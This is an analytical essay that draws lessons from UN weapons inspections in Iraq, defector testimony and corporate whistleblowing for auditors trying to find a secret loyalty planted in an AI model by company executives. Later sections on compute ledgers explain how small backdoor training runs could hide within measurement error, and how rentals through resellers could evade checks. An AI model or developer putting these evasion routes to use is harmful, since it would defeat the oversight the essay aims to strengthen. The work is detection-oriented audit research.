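Barry gives a different version, in which Ekeus recalled Kamel saying that Ekeus's own Syrian translator had been reporting to Kamel all along. This doesn't establish that the translator was at the meeting. Perhaps Kamel objected to the translator beforehand and the Jordanians supplied a replacement, which would fit both accounts, but the note doesn't record why the court provided an interpreter.

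So the specific allegation depends on Kamel's word, as Ekeus remembered it. The general worry about leaks has better support. Ekeus (2000), in *Yale-UN Oral History*, recalled that he took the worry seriously enough to let only the mission planner and the operations officer know the targets besides himself. Even the inspectors did not learn where they were going until they reached Iraq.

### Did one man hide everything?

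Blaming Kamel let Iraq's leaders disown four years of false declarations without admitting that they had lied. Few people believed the story. *The Political Scene* (1995), published in the Middle East trade journal MEES the day after the visit to the farm, called it an unconvincing attempt at damage limitation.

Kamel told the UN that the accusation was a joke, as was the claim that the documents had been hidden on his farm. He pointed out that Aziz claimed to be in charge one day and to have known nothing the next. Kamel had reasons to play down his role in the concealment, and he had certainly taken part, since he had told Jafar what to leave out of the nuclear declaration in 1991. But the farm manager said the SSO had seized the farm in August 1995, which supports Kamel's account of the documents.

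Iraq kept hiding things after Kamel left, which also counts against the one-man theory. In September 1995, a month after Aziz had promised full transparency, Iraqi officials insisted that their March chemical declaration was complete and accurate. They admitted its shortcomings only later. Iraq also threw into the Tigris some of the missile-guidance equipment it was caught buying that November, and according to Ekeus, UNSCOM had to send divers to retrieve it.

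The secret report by Iraq's intelligence service gives another reason to doubt the government's claim that Kamel hid weapons papers from the president. It lists nine complaints about his conduct, including building up a circle of loyal officials, trying to abolish ration cards and wasting money on two-level bridges and a communications tower, but it doesn't mention hiding papers. The committee's main concern was an American plot to replace Saddam, so the omission doesn't prove anything. But it is strange that the list leaves out an accusation the government had made to the UN about two weeks earlier.

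### What the public heard

UNSCOM was the first to leave Kamel's main claim out of a public account. Its October 1995 report to the Security Council said only that the meeting had produced "useful information". A week later a British MP, Llew Smith, asked what the government had learned about Iraq's weapons after the defection. Hansard (1995), the record of Parliament, shows that the minister declined to discuss contacts with other countries and referred Smith to the UN reports.

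Barry reports two reasons for the secrecy. Iraq had never produced documents to support Kamel's claim, and the inspectors hoped to bluff Saddam into disclosing more while he was unsure what Kamel had told them. The bluff made sense in the autumn of 1995, but it can't have been much use after Kamel returned to Baghdad the next year and the Iraqis could ask him. Even so, the statement stayed out of public view for more than seven years.

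The US and British governments cited Kamel in their case against Iraq. According to Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed Its Wmds*, President George W. Bush invoked him in a televised speech on 7 October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on the war. Secretary of State Colin Powell drew on his information at the Security Council on 5 February 2003, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, cited him in Parliament later that month. None of them mentioned his claim that the weapons were gone. His defection had exposed Iraq's lies about its past programmes, but an audience that heard only this would naturally take it as evidence that Iraq still had weapons.

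Newsweek obtained UNSCOM's note shortly before the invasion. A CIA spokesman called Newsweek's report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue", though the note contains the statement. Nicholas Soames, a former British defence minister, told the BBC that British intelligence had found Kamel unreliable. Dan Plesch of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, asked why the American and British governments had used Kamel's evidence when it suited them.

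Other accounts have mistakes too. The American media critics FAIR, who complained about the selective quotation, wrongly wrote that Kamel had left Iraq with crates of secret documents. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, from Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, says that he described an unknown nuclear project at a site called Sodash, where equipment was buried. In UNSCOM's note, Sodash is a new building project where workers dug up old equipment from the calutron plant at Tarmiya, and Kamel does not call the project nuclear.

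### Kamel's return

Kamel had hoped to replace Saddam, but the United States would not back him. He had given away his secrets without getting anything in return. According to The Independent, once the Americans and their allies had questioned him, they had no reason to let him leave Jordan. Early in 1996 he wrote to Saddam asking for forgiveness. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Two Handwritten Letters Addressed to Saddam Hussein* (1996) describes his attempts to explain why he left and to answer the charge of spying for America.

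Saddam promised that Kamel and his family would be safe, and Kamel went back in February 1996. Within days the regime forced Saddam's daughters to divorce Kamel and his brother, then killed both men, along with their father, their sister and her children.

### When might a departure make a company talk?

A senior executive's departure could frighten an AI company into telling auditors about a secret loyalty, but only if the executive knew about it. Kamel had run every weapons programme, so Iraq had to assume he could reveal almost anything. If only the chief executive and two engineers know about a loyalty, the finance director's departure will not worry them.

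The company's leaders also need a reason to prefer confession. Suppose they expect to lose 100 units of whatever they care about if the auditors prove the secret, and 50 if they admit it first. If there is a probability p that the executive has told the auditors, and telling is enough to prove the secret, the leaders lose 100p on average by staying silent. They then lose less by confessing when p is above 50%. If they would lose 95 by confessing, because the chief executive would lose the company and probably face prosecution anyway, p would have to be above 95%.

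Iraq's leaders had fairly little to lose by confessing, because they could blame Kamel and stay in power. A chief executive who had personally ordered a loyalty would have much more to lose. But a board that had known nothing about it could confess with little to lose, so the auditors should question the board as well.

A company that doesn't know what the executive has said is also under pressure, as Iraq was. The auditors should therefore interview the executive quickly, keep the answers secret, and ask the company broad questions. They should avoid suggesting answers to the executive, which Ekeus did when he questioned Kamel about the 25 warheads. A recording or a signed statement would be better than one participant's notes, because it would prevent arguments about what the executive said and because the company may later offer the executive money, or the old job back, in return for silence.

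The auditors should expect the company to blame whoever has left. To check that story, they would need the approvals, budgets and messages that show who else knew. Iraq withheld the equivalent papers of its weapons headquarters and defence ministry. It had 13 days between Kamel's departure and the visit to the farm to choose what the inspectors would see. An AI company would need far less time, so the auditors should try to get a preservation order on the day they learn that the executive is leaving.

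## How far can insiders be believed, and would a company's staff speak?

Hussein Kamel was right that Iraq had destroyed its weapons but wrong about many details, and in August 1995 the inspectors could not tell which of his statements to trust. They had the same trouble with other Iraqi sources. One helped them find Iraq's uranium-enrichment equipment. Another made up a story about a fleet of germ laboratories on trucks, which the United States then used in its case for war.

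### The magnets and the germ trucks

A source helped American analysts identify saucer-shaped objects in 1991 satellite images as calutron magnets. The claim was easy to check, since the magnets were 4.5 metres across and inspectors who knew what to look for could hardly mistake them. Tucker does not give the source's identity or motives, but these mattered little because the inspectors photographed the magnets within weeks and did not have to rely on the source's word.

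Curveball was the code name of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who asked for asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that he had worked on trucks that made biological weapons, and that an accident in 1998 had killed 12 people. American defence intelligence circulated nearly 100 reports based on his interviews. Colin Powell described the trucks to the Security Council on 5 February 2003 and cited an eyewitness. In 2011 Janabi told The Guardian that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

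The Germans would not let American officers question him. A US presidential commission reported in 2005 that only one American official had met him before the war. The CIA interviewed him in March 2004, a year after the invasion, and soon concluded that he had lied.

Some of his details were easy to check, and they were wrong. He said the trucks drove in and out of a warehouse at Djerf al-Nadaf, near Baghdad, but satellite images showed a wall across the route. Analysts assumed the wall was temporary or that Iraq had built it to deceive them. According to a 2005 investigation by the Los Angeles Times, UNMOVIC's inspectors searched the warehouse three days after Powell's speech, less than six weeks before the invasion. They found that the wall was real, and their samples showed no sign of biological agents.

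### The case of Khidir Hamza

Khidir Hamza is harder to judge, because he really had worked on Iraq's nuclear bomb. He left Iraq in 1994, settled in the United States and published a memoir, *Saddam's Bombmaker*, in 2000. In July 2002 he told a Senate committee that Iraq could have enough enriched uranium for three bombs by 2005. The Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

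Kamel called Hamza "a professional liar" who was useless and always looking for promotion. Hamza's name came up because of an April 1995 fax of the first page of a document supposedly written to Kamel. UNSCOM's note of the meeting links Hamza to the document without explaining how. Kamel and Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA agreed that the document was fake, but nothing in the note shows that Hamza forged it. Kamel guessed that a foreign intelligence service, possibly Egypt's, had forged it.

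Some evidence also supports Hamza. Kamel confirmed that Hamza "worked with us" and remembered the Baghdad design centre where Hamza had his office. Kamel had also just wrongly denied the crash programme to build a bomb, so he was a poor judge of who was lying about nuclear work. David Albright, a physicist who employed Hamza at a Washington research institute in the late 1990s, thought that Hamza had good information about the programme up to his departure, but later exaggerated both his own role and what Iraq had done since. That seems fair, because Hamza was guessing about anything that happened after 1994.

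### What separated good sources from bad ones

Curveball wanted asylum, Hamza had a book to sell and Kamel wanted Saddam's job. An auditor who ignored everyone with a motive would have no sources left, so it is more useful to ask whether a particular claim helped the person who made it. Curveball and Hamza became more valuable the more dangerous Iraq seemed. But Kamel, who wanted the Americans to overthrow Saddam, weakened the case for doing so when he said, correctly, that the weapons were gone.

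Direct access to the source also mattered. The UN's officials could ask Kamel about Iraq's latest admissions and watch how he reacted. American analysts read Curveball's statements in translation and summary, after someone else had decided which parts to report.

Details make a tip more believable only if a liar would probably get them wrong. Suppose an auditor initially gives a tip a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. The source gives three unrelated details. Each would check out 90% of the time if the tip is true, but only 30% of the time if the source is inventing it. Every detail that checks out multiplies the odds by 90/30, or 3. If all three check out, the odds rise to 27 to 9, or a 75% chance that the tip is true.

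Curveball, however, had once worked at Djerf al-Nadaf. He could describe the buildings and name his colleagues correctly whether or not the germ trucks existed, so confirming such details should have left the odds at about 1 to 9. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company could describe a real training run accurately and still be mistaken, or lying, about its purpose. The auditor needs details of the secret itself, such as which file contains the training examples that taught the model its loyalty.

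### Interviews with a minder in the room

Most of the Iraqis whom inspectors questioned had not volunteered. At each plant, according to Tucker, the inspectors could usually speak to only a few senior engineers and technicians. Minders stopped workers from answering questions during tours, or pressed those who spoke some English to use an interpreter. Officials who spoke fluent English sometimes pretended not to understand and asked for an interpreter, which gained them time. Others gave irrelevant answers. The minders also filmed every interview, so a worker who spoke freely had to assume that his superiors would see the recording.

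In November 2002 the Security Council tried to solve this problem with Resolution 1441. It let inspectors interview anyone in private, and take people and their families out of Iraq to do so. Iraq supplied about 400 names of people who had worked on its chemical, biological and missile programmes. Hans Blix told the Council in January 2003 that UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500. By then UNMOVIC had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad, and all of them had refused to talk without an Iraqi official present.

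Iraq then began encouraging scientists to accept UNMOVIC's interview terms. By 7 March, 10 of the 38 people UNMOVIC had asked had agreed, 7 of them in the previous week. But the authorities knew who had gone to these interviews, and might have bugged the room or questioned the scientists afterwards. Blix told the Council that it was hard to rule out such pressure inside Iraq.

Interviews abroad would have helped, though a scientist who left with a spouse and children might still have parents and cousins in Baghdad. Blix was also uneasy about such interviews and said that UNMOVIC was not a "defection agency". UNMOVIC was still preparing to request its first interviews abroad when the war began.

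Even a private interview might not have settled much. Scientists who said the weapons were gone were telling the truth, but they would have said the same with a minder beside them. UNMOVIC later wrote that Iraq's poor cooperation in 1991 had made inspectors suspicious of interviews in general.

At an AI company, the minder would probably be a company lawyer. Lawyers have legitimate reasons to sit in on interviews, but employees will assume that whatever they say goes back to the executives. The auditor should ask to interview employees without the company's lawyer and offer to pay for an independent one. Making private interviews routine for a whole team would also be safer, because if they are voluntary, the few people who accept will stand out, as they did in Baghdad.

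### Employees who exposed what inspectors had missed

Theranos, a Californian company, claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. It had two laboratories in the same building, one with ordinary commercial machines and the other with the company's own device, the Edison. When a state inspector visited in late 2013, staff showed the inspector the laboratory with the commercial machines. According to John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed the company, employees had orders not to enter or leave the Edison laboratory during the visit.

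Tyler Shultz, a young employee at Theranos, noticed that the results from its Edison machine were unreliable. Laboratories prove their accuracy through proficiency tests, in which they analyse samples from an outside body. Shultz saw that Theranos reported results for these tests from its commercial machines, not from the Edison. In March 2014 Shultz wrote to New York State's health department under a false name, and an official replied that the practice he described was a form of cheating.

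In September 2015 Erika Cheung, who had also worked in the laboratory, complained to the federal agency that regulates laboratories, describing devices that kept failing their quality checks. Inspectors went in that autumn and confirmed the failures from the laboratory's own records. Theranos later threw out two years of Edison results, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. Carreyrou checked what his informants told him too, by having his own blood tested at Theranos and at an ordinary laboratory and comparing the results.

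Dinesh Thakur exposed a similar deception at Ranbaxy, an Indian drug company. The FDA had been approving Ranbaxy's drugs based partly on data the company had made up. Thakur resigned in 2005 and wrote to the FDA, at first under a false name. He told the agency about an internal presentation that described the false data. In 2006 FDA inspectors found refrigerated drug samples that Ranbaxy should have been keeping in warmer conditions to test how long they lasted. The next year federal agents searched the company's New Jersey offices and found the presentation. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in 2013 and agreed to pay $500 million.

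Cheung and Thakur told the regulators where to look, and the companies' own records then proved the deception, so the regulators did not need to decide whether either informant was honest.

But both frauds involved many ordinary employees who handled bad results or false data. An engineer at an AI company, by contrast, might work on a model every day without seeing any sign that it has a secret loyalty. Speaking up was also expensive. Theranos's lawyers put heavy pressure on Shultz, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal costs.

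### What protects AI company staff

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first state law with whistleblower protection written for the staff of leading AI companies. Under the text published by FindLaw, a legal reference site, a developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the law does not list journalists.

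Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A crime that a person directs the model to commit does not count. An engineer who found that a model secretly served the chief executive might therefore have no catastrophic risk to report.

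The engineer would probably do better to report a violation of the law. California already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to the authorities. SB 53 adds useful grounds for such a report by forbidding large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. An executive hiding a dangerous loyalty might well have approved such a statement.

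Large developers must also set up a channel for anonymous internal reports and send their officers and directors a summary of the reports every quarter. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes an exception for officers and directors whom a report implicates. The exception would help if the chief executive were the suspect, but someone at the company has to decide whom a report implicates, and that person may work for the chief executive.

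*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late changes to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection. Only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents can report catastrophic risks under the law, and contractors and outside evaluators get no protection. The Institute for Law & AI's legal guide puts the penalty for retaliation at $10,000, while Greenberg Traurig's mentions up to $1 million. Neither fine would worry a large AI company much, though an employee can also sue for damages.

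The European Union's rules are broader. Its 2019 whistleblower directive protects contractors, former employees, job applicants, and relatives who might suffer at work because of a report. The European Commission opened an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act in November 2025, and the directive has covered such breaches since 2 August 2026. The directive also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when they reasonably believe that a company may destroy the evidence if they go to a regulator. That example fits the problem at an AI company well. It is less clear how much the directive would help an engineer who works in San Francisco.

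The United States has no federal law of this kind. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals in August (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The act would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken a law, and it would cover contractors.

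Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but list several gaps. The bill protects reports of a danger only where the company has failed to "appropriately respond", so a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. It does not explicitly protect an employee's shares or visa. It also leaves out researchers at independent organisations that test a company's models, so an auditor's staff might have no protection if they reported what they found.

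Congress could also weaken the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft would override them too. Whether the whistleblower rules survived would depend on the final wording.

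### Would anyone talk?

AI company employees already talk to reporters, though SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover disclosures to the press. More than two dozen people spoke to Mills (2026) of Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They described arguments at both companies over whether the strongest internal models were too dangerous to release, and some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

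Iraqi engineers could not have spoken out without risking their lives. An AI engineer can resign, and rival companies compete to hire people with the same skills. A resignation can also have political effects. According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, one Anthropic researcher's departure was the main reason senators began work on a bipartisan AI safety bill in 2026.

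Employees can still lose a lot of money. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak can tell who is right.

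The people who talked to Axios were describing worries that many of their colleagues shared, but a secret loyalty might be known to only three people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, including 85 core contributors, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 85 people know a secret and each independently has a 5% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^85, or about 99%. With three people it is 14%. Even that may be too high, because the executives would choose people they trusted and could make them rich.

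Researchers disagree about how far to rely on staff. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how reliable these methods are, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. They add that companies may need fewer people as AI systems take over engineering work. Both papers are mainly about large projects that would need many workers and that a government might hide. A secret loyalty could need far fewer people, so Baker and colleagues' caution fits that case better.

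Staff who don't know the secret could still contradict the executives' story. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff see, in confidence, some of the claims their employer makes to inspectors, and meeting staff regularly in person. For example, an engineer who reads that a training run in March was a routine test might remember that it used a dataset nobody would explain.

### Checking a tip without exposing its source

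Suppose an engineer tells an auditor that a training run on 12 March contained examples that taught the model to favour the chief executive. Only four people know about the run. If the auditor asks the company for the run's records, the executives will know that one of the four talked, and they may delete the data the same afternoon.

The auditor should first get the engineer's full account and separate what the engineer saw from what a colleague said and what the engineer inferred. The auditor also needs to know who else could have supplied each detail. If only the engineer knows something, the auditor can't mention it to the company.

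The auditor can then ask for the records as part of a much larger request, such as every training run from January to June, as UNSCOM's teams did when they named a large block of airspace to hide a helicopter's destination. An executive with only one thing to hide could still guess the target. The auditor should therefore make large requests regularly, before any tip arrives, so that the one prompted by a tip looks routine. The auditor should also interview everyone on the engineer's team for about the same length of time and with the same questions.

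Documents can give a source away too. A company that suspects a leak can send each employee a slightly different version of a memo and wait to see which one turns up. The auditor should never quote the source's copy or show it to anyone at the company, and should get the company's copy through a broad request. The company's copy is also better evidence, because the company can't dismiss it as a forgery.

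Auditors have to confirm a tip independently of its source. Two employees who tell the same story may both have heard it from a third. American analysts believed that other informants supported Curveball's account, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of those informants a fabricator. The company could also plant a false tip to see how the auditors react, or to embarrass them if they make it public. If the auditors searched the records quietly, a false tip would do them little harm.

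All this takes time, which a guilty executive could use to destroy evidence. A preservation order that covers the whole period would reduce the risk without revealing the auditor's interest in 12 March. If the records then contradict the engineer, the auditor should go back and ask why. The engineer may have the date wrong, or the executives may have altered the log. But the auditor would need separate evidence of tampering before concluding that the log was altered. Otherwise the auditor would repeat the mistake made over Djerf al-Nadaf, where analysts explained away a wall that contradicted their source's account.

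## Which records lay beyond Iraq's control, and which lie beyond a company's?

The safest way to check a tip is against records that the suspect doesn't hold. Iraq could burn its own files and coach its own staff, but it had bought most of its weapons technology abroad, and the sellers kept their own records. In 1995 those records helped discredit Iraq's account of its germ weapons. An AI company also buys a great deal from outsiders, but an auditor would probably learn much less about a secret loyalty from their records.

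### What Iraq's suppliers knew

From the mid-1970s to 1990, more than 200 foreign suppliers sold Iraq important equipment and materials for its chemical, biological and missile programmes, according to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005). About 80 branches of foreign banks took part in the transactions, and dozens of shipping companies helped deliver the goods. Iraq imported about 95% of the ingredients for its chemical weapons.

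A single purchase could produce a tender, a contract, a letter of credit, insurance papers and customs forms, with copies in several countries. To erase these records, Iraq would have had to persuade foreign companies, banks and customs offices to destroy their copies. Many of the sellers had not known what Iraq wanted the goods for, so they had less reason to help with a cover-up.

At first, the inspectors got most of this information from the suppliers' governments. They also approached companies directly, and could often identify them from a label, serial number or shipping mark on goods in Iraq. Codes on accounts and letters of credit at Iraqi bank branches showed which organisation's budget had paid for an order. With suppliers' help, the inspectors identified dozens of pieces of chemical equipment that Iraq had not declared.

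Even an unsuccessful order could leave evidence with the supplier. Iraq flatly denied trying to buy anthrax strains suited to weapons, but the potential supplier confirmed to UNSCOM that Iraq had tried.

Iraq knew that some suppliers had talked but not exactly what they had said, so in many cases it named suppliers the inspectors had never heard of. The inspectors' secrecy also encouraged governments to share more. Some handed over their most sensitive information only once they were satisfied that the UN could protect it.

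When governments began restricting sales in the 1980s, Iraq made its purchases harder to trace. It obtained over 1,000 tonnes of chemical weapons ingredients through chains of brokers in other countries, sometimes using false certificates that named a different final buyer. The brokers hid the real customer from the manufacturer, but their own bank accounts and shipping papers gave investigators more places to look. Iraqi intelligence officers paid some brokers in cash, which left less of a paper trail.

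A supplier's records could also be accurate and still not reveal what a product was for. According to Tucker, Iraq bought its giant calutron magnets from a European foundry as rough castings, then finished them in Iraq. The foundry could have confirmed the sale without knowing that the castings had anything to do with uranium.

Some governments and suppliers did not want to disclose how much they had helped Iraq. UNSCOM (1999) was still waiting for several governments to reply almost eight years after the inspections began. The inspectors couldn't always get records held abroad, even though Iraq couldn't destroy them.

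### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Growth medium is a mixture of nutrients for growing bacteria. Hospital laboratories use small amounts to identify infections, while a germ weapons factory needs it in bulk. The inspectors found some in Iraq, used the original packaging to trace a supplier, and learned which types and amounts Iraq had bought from that supplier.

In April 1995 UNSCOM (1995) reported that an Iraqi purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988 alone. Inspectors could account for about 22 tonnes, which was still in storage:

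39 − 22 = 17 tonnes missing

The missing 17 tonnes did not prove that Iraq had made weapons. Iraq said it had bought the medium for hospital laboratories and had ordered too much by mistake. UNSCOM tested this explanation by comparing the order with what hospitals needed. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year between 1987 and 1994:

39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 195 years

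The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years. In five years the hospitals would have used at most 1,000 kilograms, less than 3% of what Iraq had bought, and the missing 17 tonnes alone would have lasted them 85 years.

The packaging was also wrong for hospitals. Growth medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals normally buy it in packs of 0.1 to 1 kilogram. Iraq's came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The country's hospitals together used 200 kilograms a year, so a single 25-kilogram drum would have supplied them all for more than six weeks. The order also left out the types that hospitals use most, and the types Iraq bought were suitable for producing anthrax and botulinum.

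Iraq called the order a one-off mistake, but UNSCOM had information that Iraq bought more in 1989 and 1990. Meanwhile, the health ministry kept buying its usual small quantities through its own import office, including a few kilograms of two types only months after the purchasing agency had imported 2.25 tonnes of them. The ministry would hardly have needed those few kilograms if the agency had been buying for the ministry's hospitals.

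Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to hospitals in the provinces, where rioters destroyed all of it, along with the records, after the Gulf War. Suspiciously, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Nobody had restocked the damaged hospitals, although Iraq still had tonnes of the same medium in good condition. Iraq produced documents to show that the health ministry had received the shipment, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

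The least reliable number in UNSCOM's calculation was the hospitals' annual use, which came from Iraqi declarations that kept changing. It may have been too low. British records printed in Hansard (1998) include a January 1992 export licence for 1,095 kilograms of growth medium, to be used for cholera control in Iraqi hospital laboratories. A licence doesn't prove that the hospitals received or used the medium. But even if they used 1,000 kilograms every year, 39 tonnes would have lasted 39 years, so Iraq's explanation still fails.

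UNSCOM told the Security Council there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of the medium to make germ weapons. According to Tucker, UNSCOM's detective work persuaded the Council to keep sanctions in place despite pressure from France and Russia. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing biological agents. UNMOVIC says the inspectors used the supplier's data to press for this admission, and Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995), a magazine report from that month, also linked the admission to the missing 17 tonnes. But Iraq badly wanted sanctions to end, and without the pressure of sanctions it might have gone on denying everything.

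The calculation could not show how much anthrax Iraq had made or whether any was left. According to the Commonwealth Institute, UNSCOM ended its work without establishing what had happened to about 2,160 kilograms of growth medium.

### Watching imports from both ends

UNSCOM had to reconstruct the 1988 purchases years later. To catch later purchases before the goods arrived, it worked with the IAEA and the UN Security Council's sanctions committee to develop a system for monitoring Iraq's imports. The Security Council approved the system in *Resolution 1051* in March 1996.

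The system required Iraq and the exporting country's government each to notify a joint UNSCOM and IAEA unit before any shipment of listed goods that had both civilian and military uses. Inspectors could then check the goods at the border, in storage and at the factory or laboratory that used them, and compare the notices with Iraq's half-yearly declarations. If only one side reported a shipment, the inspectors would know to ask about it.

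Growth medium was among the listed goods. In July 1997 Britain licensed the export of 1,670.7 kilograms to an Iraqi state company for use in hospital laboratories, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1998). That was more than eight years' supply at the rate of use Iraq had once declared, but this time UNSCOM could monitor what happened to it.

UNSCOM (1996) called the system the "final building block" of its long-term monitoring, and UNMOVIC later judged it very successful. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities* reports no evidence that Iraq tried to use any declared imports for banned weapons between 1996 and 1998. But inspectors found listed goods that had bypassed the system. Iraq said its factories had bought these on the "local market", from private Iraqi traders.

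After the inspectors left in December 1998, foreign governments kept sending notices of trade with Iraq, but Iraq stopped sending its own, and nobody could check the goods there. Between 1999 and 2002, Iraq imported at least 380 engines for a missile that UNMOVIC later found to exceed the permitted range. The notices worked well for reported trade, but finding the rest still required inspectors in Iraq.

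### Who holds records of an AI company's work?

An AI developer also leaves records with other organisations. An auditor might learn something from each of these:

| Outsider | Records it may hold | What the auditor could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud or data-centre operator | Bills, account names and times of use | Whether the company left a training run out of its log | The operator may not know what the run was for |
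| Chip supplier | Deliveries, serial numbers and repairs | Whether the company has undeclared chips | The supplier doesn't know how the company used them |
| Power company | Electricity use at each site | Whether a site was unusually busy | One meter may cover thousands of chips |
| Data-labelling contractor | Instructions, examples and invoices | What behaviour the company wanted to teach | The company can have an AI model write the examples instead |
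| Customer or outside evaluator | Dated answers from earlier versions of a model | When the model's behaviour changed | They may never have asked a revealing question |

Data-labelling contractors employ people to write or grade the example answers that developers use in post-training. If a company told a contractor to prefer answers that favoured the company's chief executive, the instruction might survive in the contractor's files. But an executive planting a secret loyalty would have good reason not to involve contractors.

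Customers' records may be more useful, because the executive can't avoid having customers. Suppose a bank has saved a model's answers to political questions since January. If the answers began to follow the chief executive's views in April, the auditor knows, without asking the company, roughly when the model changed. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds only about 0.01% or less to the cost of running a large model.

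Like Iraq's suppliers, these outsiders might not want to help. A cloud operator might own shares in the developer or depend on its business, and might have promised to keep the records confidential. The auditor would then need a court order, or a right of access that the developer had agreed to in advance.

The UN's import system suggests a way to check how much computing a developer uses. Each month, the developer and its cloud operator could separately report the amount to the auditor, who would ask about any discrepancy. An executive could evade this check by renting chips through a reseller or in another company's name, much as Iraqi factories bought from private traders. Scher suggests that governments could use financial intelligence to spot chip rentals, but a small payment to a reseller would be easy to miss.

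### A ledger of computing

The auditor could try to account for a company's computing as UNSCOM accounted for growth medium. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. The usual unit is the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour, which is also how the industry bills its customers. Take the same company as before, with 10,000 chips and 7.2 million chip-hours a month. The auditor subtracts everything the company says it did. With invented figures, the ledger might look like this:

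| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Total available | 7,200,000 |
| Training a new model (6,000 chips all month) | 4,320,000 |
| Answering customers (2,500 chips all month) | 1,800,000 |
| Logged experiments | 720,000 |
| Repairs and idle time | 216,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 144,000 |

The gap is 2% of the total, equal to 200 chips working all month. If the company had secretly used 3,000 chips to train another large model, the gap would be more than 2 million chip-hours and very hard to explain.

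A secret loyalty might need far less computing. Adding one in a post-training run on 64 chips over three days would take 4,608 chip-hours, or 0.064% of the month's total, and 31 such runs would fit into the gap in the ledger. In Iraq, the missing growth medium was about 44% of the 1988 imports. A shortfall of 0.064% of those imports would have been 25 kilograms, or one small drum.

The auditor can't make the ledger precise enough to find a run that small, because a chip that is switched on may not be doing much. According to Baker and colleagues, chips can work at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their maximum speed. Suppose the company says its chips averaged 40% while training the new model, but the auditor thinks they could have averaged 44%. The training should then have taken about 3.93 million chip-hours instead of 4.32 million. The difference is big enough to hide 85 of the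 small runs, but it may also be there because the company's engineers were a little less efficient than the auditor expected.

Electricity records have a similar problem. Baker and colleagues note that the speed at which Meta trained its Llama 3 model varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. Even 1% is more than 15 times the share of the month's computing that the secret run would use.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small uses could go undetected within the margin of error. Scher concludes that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because its only notable physical footprint is its chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips.

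Scher cites an estimate that each innovation that needed less computing power than eight H100 chips took under about 10²¹ calculations. A chip running at 40% of its maximum speed of 10¹⁵ calculations a second could do this in about 700 hours. The comparison is rough because the innovations were new training methods, not loyalties. Still, Iraq needed large amounts of growth medium to fill its bombs, whereas important AI work can take less than 0.01% of this company's monthly computing.

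Repeating a training run is a more promising check than measuring the computing it used. *Summary*, a guide to verification from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests rerunning some of a data centre's logged work on hardware that both sides trust. It also suggests identifying types of work from their power use and network traffic, but warns that such indirect methods are hard to make reliable against someone trying to cheat.

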